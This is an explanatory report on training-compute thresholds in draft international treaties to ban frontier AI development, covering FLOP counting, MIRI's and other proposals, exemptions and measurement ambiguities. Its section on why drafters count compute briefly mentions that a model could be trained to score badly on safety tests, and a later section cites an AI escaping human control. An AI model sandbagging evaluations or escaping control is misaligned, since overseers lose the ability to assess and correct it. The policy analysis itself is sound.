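# Training-compute thresholds as the trigger of an international ban on frontier AI development

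## What is a training-compute threshold, and why would a treaty use one?

A training-compute threshold is the amount of arithmetic, set in a law or treaty, at which a legal duty or ban begins to apply to whoever trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it does well on a large body of data. The largest models need so much arithmetic that their developers run thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Since 2023 governments have used such thresholds to identify models that need closer scrutiny. Several draft treaties would go further and forbid training above a stated amount. One, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. MIRI is a research organisation that wants states to halt the development of superintelligence until they can do it safely.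 No treaty of this kind is in force.

### Counting operations

A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train it. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP per second, despite the similar name, measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. One such chip would need about a century to reach 10^24 FLOP and 5,300 of them would need a week, but a limit on training compute treats the two cases alike.

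In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Post-training covers everything after that, including fine-tuning (more training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. A single answer takes very little compute, but the answers of a popular service can add up to more compute than was used to train the model.

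These stages can differ hugely in size. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, 119,000 hours of teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 hours of post-training. Post-training, which included distillation from a sister model, DeepSeek-R1, took less than 0.2 per cent of the total. A treaty drafter who ignored post-training in 2024 would have left out almost none of the computation. Whether to count it matters more now, because large-scale reinforcement learning has since produced big gains in capability, according to Anthropic's own figures, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

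Pre-training compute is easy to estimate on paper. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the usual rule. Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model computes its prediction, which makes two operations. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, so four more. The sum is six operations per parameter per token:

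training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters. In a dense model every parameter works on every token. A sparse model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and the idle ones cost almost nothing. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and its pre-training ran through 14.8 trillion tokens:

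6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Anyone who put in all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high. Used properly, the rule is accurate enough for regulators. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI, the European Commission (2025) offers it to developers of large dense language models and accepts any method accurate to within 30 per cent. An error of that size matters only for a developer already close to the threshold.

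### A scale from 10^22 to 10^27

Each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much arithmetic. The examples below give a rough sense of scale. Several of the figures, including GPT-4's, are estimates by outsiders, because leading developers mostly keep theirs secret.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Landmark | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 | Skill at arithmetic appears abruptly during the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, after earlier models had scored close to zero | *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* |
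| 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 | Eight small models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters | European Commission |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | Worked out above |
| 4 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | MIRI |
| About 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023 | *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* |
| 10^26 | A run costing about $70 million in rented chips at 2024 prices | Heim and Koessler |

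Fewer models use very large amounts of training compute than outsiders had assumed. Faisal reports that in December 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Estimates around 10^27 FLOP are mostly guesswork. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, had expected Anthropic's next large pre-training run to take 6 × 10^27 FLOP. After the disclosure he lowered his estimate to perhaps 1.5 × 10^27, and such a large change in response to one piece of news makes the estimate weak evidence.

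### Why drafters count an input

A treaty might use a training-compute threshold because a developer can calculate the total compute before training starts, which lets a government refuse permission before the model exists. MIRI agrees that banning dangerous capabilities directly would be ideal, but its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that people learn a model's capabilities only after training it, when a sufficiently dangerous model may already be impossible to contain. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes further weaknesses of testing. A test can reveal an ability but can hardly prove that one is absent, evaluators share no standard method, and a developer with a reason to score badly could train a model to do so.

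MIRI lists four advantages of compute as a measure: it roughly tracks capability, developers can measure it in advance, outsiders can check it, and it tracks cost. Heim and Koessler add that compute is simple to calculate and that a developer can't easily cut it without ending up with a weaker model.

The link between compute and capability is the most important and the most disputed. It rests on scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell smoothly as compute grew. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by roughly 11 per cent. A treaty, however, is concerned with risk rather than prediction error. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute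 correlates with loss, loss with capabilities and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and they conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". Better algorithms further weaken the relationship between compute and risk by getting more capability out of the same compute.

The claim that training compute can be measured in advance is better supported. The two inputs to the formula are design decisions, and a company about to commit tens of thousands of chips has a strong commercial reason to get them right. A developer who knows the compute in advance is also unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, as could easily happen if the threshold were a level of ability.

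Outside verification probably matters more in a treaty than in national law, because a government can order its own companies to disclose their records but can't order a rival's companies to do so. Cloud providers already bill customers by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into operations. Heim and Koessler point out that a provider can confirm the total number of operations without seeing the model's design or training data, and suggest that this could support commitments between states. This requires inspectors to know where the chips are, and MIRI concedes that large hidden clusters would remain a problem.

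A high threshold also spares students, start-ups and most universities, because they can't afford to reach it. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. That figure covers only the final run and assumes an optimistic price. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. The protection weakens over time, because the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but over 200 had done so by the time of *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A low threshold offers less protection. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, which a great many organisations could afford, so a ban at that level would have to bind far more actors than the handful of companies at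 the frontier.

### Reporting, licensing and banning

A compute threshold can trigger a reporting duty, a licence requirement or a ban. Under a reporting duty, developers can train freely but must tell the government, usually including the results of safety tests. Under a licence requirement, they must wait for permission. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, an American proposal, would have required developers of lower-compute models to register and run benchmark tests, and developers of higher-compute models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or release. A ban prohibits training above the threshold, perhaps with a narrow exception such as a multinational safety project. MIRI's draft combines licensing with a ban, requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and prohibiting runs above that.

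Existing laws have mostly attached light duties to compute thresholds. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, attached reporting duties to 10^26 operations, and the EU AI Act attaches notification, testing and risk-management duties to 10^25. Heim and Koessler largely approve of both because they use compute as an "initial filter". They think a threshold should help regulators see which models might cause large-scale harm and make companies spend money on understanding those risks. Closer examination of each model then decides which safeguards it needs. The general principle is that the cruder the measure, the less costly and less final the duties based on it should be. They add that, all else equal, a stricter duty calls for a higher threshold.

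MIRI's draft instead uses a crude measure to trigger an outright ban. Its threshold is also a tenth of the one at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk and adds notification and testing duties. Whether this is defensible depends on how much harm mistakes would do.

A filter set too low makes the developer of a harmless model file notices and run tests, though under the EU AI Act the developer can then argue that its model poses no systemic risk and shed the extra duties. If the filter is too high, a worrying model escapes scrutiny until somebody notices and the regulator lowers the threshold. Something like this has already happened. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point for regulation when it backed SB 53, a California bill. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish now says that relying on that number left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside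 the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 instead.

Mistakes in a ban are harder to undo. If the threshold is too low, nobody trains the harmless model, so its medical and scientific uses are lost and nobody can test it to discover the mistake. If the threshold is too high, a developer may legally build the kind of system the treaty is meant to prevent. MIRI acknowledges both risks, and that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. It argues for caution, comparing the situation to driving in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where the driver should brake hard.

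The disagreement with Heim and Koessler is over the words "all else equal". If one missed model could do permanent damage, all else is not equal, and a ban with a low threshold can make sense even though compute is a crude measure. If dangerous models would show warning signs first and governments could withdraw them, the filter looks much better, since it keeps most of the benefits and lets regulators learn from its errors. Measuring compute can't settle which of these is true. MIRI's draft lets people keep using models that predate the agreement, including those above the limit. Researchers could study these to judge whether the limit was too cautious, though they would learn little about the larger models the ban had prevented.

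## What do the draft treaties forbid, and above what number?

Two of the draft treaties ban training above the same number, 10^24 FLOP, but they treat existing models, exceptions and enforcement very differently. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote the earlier one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), as a complete text of fourteen articles. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote the later one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for MIRI. It has fifteen articles and a commentary. MIRI's shorter *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps the same numbers. The main thresholds in other proposals range from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, and in several of them crossing the threshold does not trigger an automatic ban.

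### Two bans at 10^24 FLOP

Miotti and Wasil use two thresholds. Above 10^21 FLOP, the Danger Threshold, anyone who develops or uses a system must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. Above 10^24 FLOP, the Moratorium Threshold, each state must prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems by both civilians and armed forces.

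The Danger Threshold is low enough to cover even small models. The eight small models in the European Commission's guidelines were each trained with at least 75 times the threshold compute, and the smallest has 0.6 billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop. Since the duty falls on users as well as developers, somebody running such a model at home would have to show compliance. The drafters probably didn't intend that, and negotiators would need to narrow the clause.

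The same treaty also requires states to prohibit human-level AI, superintelligence and other highly dangerous systems, regardless of how much compute went into them. It defines human-level AI as AI that matches human performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks and isn't limited to one field. It includes no test for whether a system meets this definition, and a lawyer in 2026 could plausibly argue that several models on sale already do.

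The older text does not exempt existing models, so its ban on possession and use would make GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 illegal as soon as the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them (the parameter files needed to run a model), so Scher and colleagues think nobody could stop people from using them. They seem to be right, and this is a serious defect in the older text. Regulating transfer and use still has a purpose, because a treaty that covered only training would let a company in a member state buy a forbidden model from a country outside the treaty.

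Miotti and Wasil's treaty would bind any state that ratifies it and would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so two countries with no AI industry could bring it into force. A member could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The parties would promise to negotiate an agency to enforce the ban, but the treaty doesn't create one, so the ban would begin before there were any international inspectors.

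MIRI's agreement has three numbers:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, training needs no approval.
- From 10^22 to 10^24, a state must report each run before it starts, handing over the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the FLOP. The run then needs approval.
- Above 10^24, states must forbid training altogether. For post-training the ban begins at 10^23, and any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.

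People may keep using older models of any size, and may modify them with compute up to the 10^23 limit. A developer could still adapt an old model to new work, since DeepSeek-V3's original post-training took roughly a sixteenth of that amount, judging by its chip-hours. But the large reinforcement-learning runs that have driven recent progress may well exceed the limit. Adding up successive small runs raises separate problems.

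For a training run in the middle band, inspectors from the United States and China must both be physically present at the training site, and both must agree in writing before the run starts. Either can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list. The Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the agreement, keeps that list, can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause. A university in France or India would therefore need the signatures of an American and a Chinese official to train a model with 10^23 FLOP.

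An earlier version of the same article, on the website If Anyone Builds It, set the same numbers but had a softer procedure. The website accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In that version, applications went to an international agency and counted as approved if it did not respond within 30 days or ask for more time. States could appeal against excessive delays, and the agency kept details of declared runs confidential unless it found a violation. Under the November text, a lack of response no longer counts as approval, and the Technical Body shares its information with the US and Chinese governments.

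The change suits two powers that don't trust each other or an intermediary agency. It also lets each of them delay the other's research, or anyone else's, because Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors and provides no appeal against them.

The agreement allows some exceptions to its ban. Its Technical Body may authorise "carveouts", including runs above 10^24 FLOP, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. The Executive Council oversees the body and starts with only two members, the United States and China, either of which can veto an exception. The earlier version instead required a two-thirds vote of the council. As the council grew, exceptions would be harder to obtain under the veto than under the two-thirds rule.

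The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also covers much more than training runs. States would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities within 120 days, and would restrict research into more efficient training methods. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips. A member could withdraw on twelve months' notice. According to MIRI, the other members could take steps during that time to ensure that it didn't keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence.

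### Inferring purpose from a number

Article I of MIRI's agreement forbids the development of superintelligence, which Article II defines as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors couldn't apply that definition to a half-trained model, and testing a finished one would be reckless. Under Article II(2)(a), therefore, any AI development that breaks the limits in Article IV without the Technical Body's authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

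Suppose a company trains a translation model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without seeking approval. Under an ordinary licensing law this would be a regulatory offence, perhaps a serious one, but under the agreement's presumption it counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. If the company's government knowingly allowed the training, it has breached the agreement's central promise. Article XII allows other members to respond to credible evidence of such an attempt with trade restrictions, visa bans and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facility.

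According to MIRI, members may use force only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives, and must stop once the forbidden activity stops. The Executive Council reviews whether an attack was necessary and proportionate. At an earlier stage, a state has five days to answer an inquiry. But there is no procedure for rebutting the presumption itself, whereas a developer under the EU AI Act can argue that its model is harmless despite its size.

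The case for the clause is still fairly strong. Without it, enforcement would depend on proving what a rival country's engineers intended, and every government would describe its own project as harmless. Scher and colleagues also want to prevent someone from creating superintelligence by accident, which a ban based on intent would not cover. They defend numerical limits on similar grounds, since a number prevents arguments over what a word means, and they cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

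As a factual claim, the presumption would often be wrong. MIRI itself believes that today's frontier models, which are far above the threshold, aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense. A better defence is that the treaty would change who trains large models. Almost everyone who trains above 10^24 FLOP today is an ordinary developer. Under a ban, those who did so would mostly be people willing to defy two superpowers, and they would deserve more suspicion. This defence doesn't justify applying the presumption to a laboratory that miscounted and exceeded the threshold by five per cent.

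It is also unclear how small a training run could trigger the presumption. An unreported run of 10^23 FLOP is below the prohibition threshold, but it still breaks the rule that such runs need approval. If that rule is one of the "limits described in Article IV", the lack of approval would be enough to trigger the presumption. Negotiators would have to settle this, because the clause might help to justify an attack.

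The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, bans toxic chemicals and their ingredients unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and are held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Factories now use phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, to make plastics. The convention allows a plant to produce thousands of tonnes of it for this use but prohibits even a single shell filled with it.

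Quantities in the convention mainly determine who must file a declaration. A plant site must be declared if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene or a similar industrial chemical. The convention also limits each state to a total of one tonne of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, and allows them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Any amount intended for use in war is illegal, even below that limit.

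A purpose test would suit AI less well than it suits chemicals. Phosgene for shells and phosgene for plastics go to different places, and inspectors can follow them. But a general-purpose model that a company trains to write software may also be good at breaking into computer networks, because the two skills overlap so much. Scher and colleagues note that many AI laboratories openly aim to build systems that surpass people at all cognitive tasks. A ban on that aim would cover those laboratories today, but only until they rewrote their mission statements.

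The convention's approach still has an advantage, because it covers new poisons that nobody has listed, whereas a treaty with only a compute limit would miss a dangerous model trained just below the limit. Both drafts with a 10^24 limit try to close this gap by adding a general ban on superintelligence, which is difficult to recognise.

### Oversight above the line, and much higher caps

In other proposals, exceeding the compute threshold triggers inspection rather than an automatic ban. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose what they call a conditional treaty. Above the threshold, developers would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that already test models in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, would examine a model at intervals during development.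 If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make sure the developer paused.

The conditional treaty contains no number. The institutes would choose the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. Ideally, the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only with the United States and China as members.

When nobody knows whether a model is safe, MIRI's agreement still stops a large run. Under the conditional treaty, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Yet Scholefield and colleagues also describe evaluation as an immature science, and quote the British institute's view that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Much of the treaty's effect would therefore depend on who ran the institutes. An institute that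 took both the burden of proof and the limits of testing seriously would refuse nearly every frontier model, in effect banning them, while a more lenient one would approve most of them.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) would ban training above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's threshold. Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, would also cap the running speed of a finished system at 10^20 FLOP per second, about the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Unlike the training limit, the speed cap would restrict models that already exist.

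Below these caps, Aguirre proposes graduated duties. Developers would report the compute of any model above 10^25 FLOP. Licensing would depend on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence (roughly, expert-level performance). A system strong in two of these would need registration before training, and one strong in all three would need a national authority to approve its safety plan. Its developer would also be liable for any harm it caused, even without proof of fault, unless the developer could show that the system was safe. Systems above either cap would stay illegal until states agreed to lift that cap.

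The process leading to a treaty would begin with the US government asking companies that operate in the country or use American-made chips to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, it would require registration and controls on chips. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and the other countries able to make advanced chips, with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Control over chip supply would pressure other countries to join.

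When Aguirre chose 10^27, no existing model had used that much compute. The cap still looks generous, since it would not have restricted most of the Claude models of 2026, which used less than a tenth of that amount. The proposal's compute cap is a backstop against runaway superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that a cap is unlikely to prevent seriously disruptive AI unless it is quite low, and relies on liability and licensing for that.

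*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) is a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, promoted by the campaign group ControlAI. It begins with national laws, followed by international institutions and then research into AI that people can control. Aguirre describes it as more centralised than his own plan, with outright prohibitions where he prefers graduated restrictions. One prohibition would stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. A reader on the forum LessWrong thought this too onerous, and a member of the team replied that it covered only systems "found via mathematical optimization", not code that people write. Another comment pointed out that that description fits nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. In a separate policy brief, ControlAI proposes national regulators to oversee companies whose models pass "certain compute thresholds and general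 intelligence benchmarks".

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues focus on making a ban physically hard to break in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). They include Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI. Their "Compute Pause Button" would build limits into the hardware, for example by shutting down a large cluster of chips once it passed a set amount of computation. The paper sets no threshold and mentions 10^25 FLOP only as an example of the figures under discussion. A treaty could adopt this enforcement design, but much of the hardware it needs does not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technology, finds that international proposals depend on mechanisms that are not yet reliable enough, including meters on chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained.

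Scholefield and colleagues also collect the numbers from several older proposals. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested requiring licences above 10^24 FLOP. An international body would certify countries, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. PauseAI's plan uses 10^25 FLOP alongside a model's size and expected abilities. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation reserves training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory, which may not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), also proposes such a laboratory. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of mental work.

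| Proposal | Duties begin (FLOP) | Ban begins (FLOP) | Who may exceed the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | 10^24 | Nobody named |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^22 | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | Holders of a carve-out |
| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC) | A lower threshold, without a figure | 10^24 | The consortium |
| Bilge | 10^23 | 10^23; 2.5 × 10^25 for the joint laboratory | The joint laboratory, up to its own limit |
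| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | No automatic ban | Does not apply |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | Depends on test results | Does not apply |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Left to the safety institutes | Depends on audits | Nobody exempt |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27, or 10^20 per second in operation | Nobody, until states lift the cap |

The proposed thresholds differ partly because they serve different purposes. MIRI wants to halt progress, so it chose a threshold below the level at which it expects danger. Aguirre's cap is the outer limit of a system that relies mostly on other rules. MIRI shares the figure of 10^24 with Miotti and Wasil, but the two proposals count operations in different number formats.

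### Should one international project be exempt?

Hausenloy and colleagues would make MAGIC the only institution allowed to train above the cap. It would operate from one highly secure site, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, or from a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Its researchers would first build systems about as capable as the best existing ones, but in ways that people can understand and keep within bounds. They would move on to stronger systems only after proving these safe, and would otherwise stop. Member states would share the benefits, which would give countries without an AI industry a reason to join.

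Miotti and Wasil (2023) argue in *Taking control* that with everyone else below the cap, the MAGIC consortium could study powerful systems without racing anyone. Their treaty text from the same year is less clear about whether such a body would be exempt from the cap. It provides for negotiations on an agency that would research highly powerful AI, and lets that agency lift the moratorium once it has compelling evidence of safety, but it grants no exemption in the meantime.

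The objection to exempting the consortium is that no threshold seems to suit the exemption. If the threshold is low enough that everyone is confident crossing it is harmless, governments will want to cross it for their own important projects and will ask why only the consortium may do so. If it is high enough that crossing it might be catastrophic, the consortium shouldn't cross it either, because an AI that escapes human control is equally dangerous whether a company or an international body built it. A ban without exceptions is also easier to defend to a sceptical public than letting a chosen, responsible group try something that could kill everyone.

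MIRI's carve-outs support the first half of the argument. A limit of 10^24 FLOP catches harmless work as well as dangerous work, and the drafters already need exceptions for cars and medicine. But these exceptions cover only particular uses, and no institution gets general permission to build stronger general-purpose models.

Supporters of MAGIC can reply that compute is only part of the risk. A cautious laboratory with good security, no competitors and a rule for when to stop is less likely to cause a disaster than a company rushing to release a product, even if both use 10^26 FLOP. Such a laboratory would reduce the risks from haste and theft, but it still wouldn't know how to control the system it trained. Much of the research could also be done without an exemption, on large models that already exist. The exemption adds permission to train new ones. MAGIC would want this early on, because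 it planned to start at the level of GPT-4, which took about twenty times the cap to train.

Aguirre argues that no existing institution could develop AI this powerful without inviting attack, because rival states would fear losing control of the system or seeing someone else control it. He allows that governments might create a trustworthy institution. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* builds on earlier plans for central control. To address rival states' fears, it proposes giving every participating nation, as well as the international body, the means to monitor and halt dangerous development. That would reassure the members, but it would also let any one of them stop the project.

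As a compromise, Bilge's second limit lets the joint laboratory go further than others but still restricts it. Scher and colleagues instead list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, along with a research field that has spent years solving the problem of control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* is more favorable to an international project and includes a draft treaty in plain English, but it calls such a project feasible and desirable only "tentatively". It is more confident that somebody should work out the details in case political opinion shifts suddenly.

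On present evidence, waiting looks better than exempting a laboratory from the start. If the ban exists because nobody can control a more powerful system, anyone asking for an exemption should first show that they can control one.

### What governments have agreed

Researchers and campaigners wrote all of these drafts, and governments have not agreed to anything like them. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen AI companies each voluntarily promised to publish their own thresholds for intolerable risk. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of November 2026, also sets no common limits on risk, and it doesn't specify a number of operations above which training must stop.

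MIRI expects any move toward its agreement to be gradual. In the sequence it outlines, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for such things as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips within their own borders. They then open secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. After that, they negotiate limits that each can verify.

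## How are the operations in a single training run counted?

An inspector can count the operations in a training run from the model's design or from the chips that trained it. The design count is the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. The chip count multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can perform, according to its maker. Utilisation is the average share of that peak that the chips reach during the run. It is usually between 20 and 60 per cent for language models, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for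 another calculation to finish.

### One run, two totals

For DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, the design count is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer also reported 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on its cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with the same peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At full speed the chips would have performed:

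(2.664 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The chips didn't run at full speed, so the total depends on the utilisation assumed. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, recommend assuming 30 per cent for language models, which gives 2.8 × 10^24 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 50 per cent in their worked examples, which gives 4.7 × 10^24. The design count implies 35 per cent. All three totals are well above MIRI's limit of 10^24, but a run a third as large would be legal if 30 per cent were assumed and illegal if 50 per cent were.

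A developer can measure utilisation instead of assuming it, but the usual measure makes the check circular. It divides the tokens processed per second by the most the chips could process, given the model's design. Putting that figure into the chip formula just repeats the design count, because the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out. An independent check needs a utilisation figure measured from the chips' activity.

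Even with honest records, the two totals will differ. To save memory, developers often throw away intermediate results and compute them again when needed. Repeating the whole forward calculation adds two operations per parameter per token, making eight instead of six, so the chips do a third more work than the design count shows. Idle chips inflate the total if the assumed utilisation is too high. When hardware fails, the developer goes back to the last saved copy and repeats the steps since then, but this has only a small effect. Failures interrupted the training of Meta's Llama 3 about every three hours, yet Erben and colleagues put the loss of utilisation at only 1 per cent.

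The simple rule for counting operations from a model's design leaves out the arithmetic of comparing each token with the others in the same text, which grows with the text's length. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

Across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both methods, the two totals differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would make developers report both totals and then average them, but their main text uses the geometric mean and their annex uses the harmonic mean. If one method gives 8.5 × 10^23 operations and the other gives 1.19 × 10^24, the geometric mean is just over 10^24 and the harmonic mean is just under it. A limit of 10^24 would then make the run illegal only if the geometric mean were used.

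Averaging has another, worse fault under a ban, because a developer could lower the official total by understating the design count. Using the higher total would remove that incentive, but honest developers' repeated and wasted work would then count toward their totals.

### What counts as one operation?

Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 binary digits, called bits. Halving the number of bits reduces precision but typically lets the same chip do twice as many operations per second. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits. An inspector who used the 8-bit peak speed and 50 per cent utilisation would therefore get 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the figure above, from the same chips and 54 days.

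The count also depends on how the treaty defines an operation. Miotti and Wasil define FLOP as 32-bit operations and give no rule for other formats. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, but a literal reading would count almost none of them because so few were 32-bit. Suppose, for simplicity, that they were all 8-bit. If four 8-bit operations count as one 32-bit operation, the total is 8.2 × 10^23, which is below the treaty's limit of 10^24. If every operation counts as one, the total is 3.3 × 10^24 and the model is illegal. Converting by bits would also let developers perform more operations within the limit by using shorter numbers, up to 8 × 10^24 with 4-bit arithmetic.

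Scher and colleagues' draft closes this gap by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total in the format used, whichever is higher, so using shorter numbers doesn't lower the count. If two 8-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation, DeepSeek-V3's training run has a 16-bit equivalent of 1.6 × 10^24 operations, but the plain total of 3.3 × 10^24 applies because it is higher.

The draft doesn't explain how to calculate an "equivalent", although a separate definition weights chip speed by the number of bits. If the same weighting applied to training, each 32-bit operation would count double. That seems unjustified, since Erben and colleagues report that 32-bit training gives only a marginally better model than 16-bit training with the same number of operations. The draft also doesn't make clear whether "whichever is higher" applies to the whole run or to each operation. A run with 8.5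 × 10^23 8-bit operations and 10^23 32-bit operations would total 9.5 × 10^23 if it applies to the whole run and 1.05 × 10^24 if it applies to each operation. Few real runs use so much 32-bit arithmetic, but a sentence in the treaty would settle which reading is correct.

It would be simpler to count every operation as one, whatever its number format. The European Commission does this, as does the *Issue Brief* (2024) on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers. The Forum's rule also covers whole-number arithmetic, which a treaty that mentions only floating-point operations might miss.

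Erben and colleagues also favour equal counting, except for experimental models that use about one bit per parameter. For these, they suggest that the factor of six could fall to 0.16, based on how much less energy such arithmetic uses. A treaty shouldn't include this exception, because the limit applies to operations rather than energy, and the change would let a developer train with about 38 times as much data or as many parameters.

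### Models that use only some of their parameters

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router picks which sub-networks, or "experts", handle each token. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters of such models. The chip count needs no such adjustment, because idle experts don't occupy the chips. The Frontier Model Forum lets developers leave out the router and other small items, as long as the omissions together change the total by less than 5 per cent.

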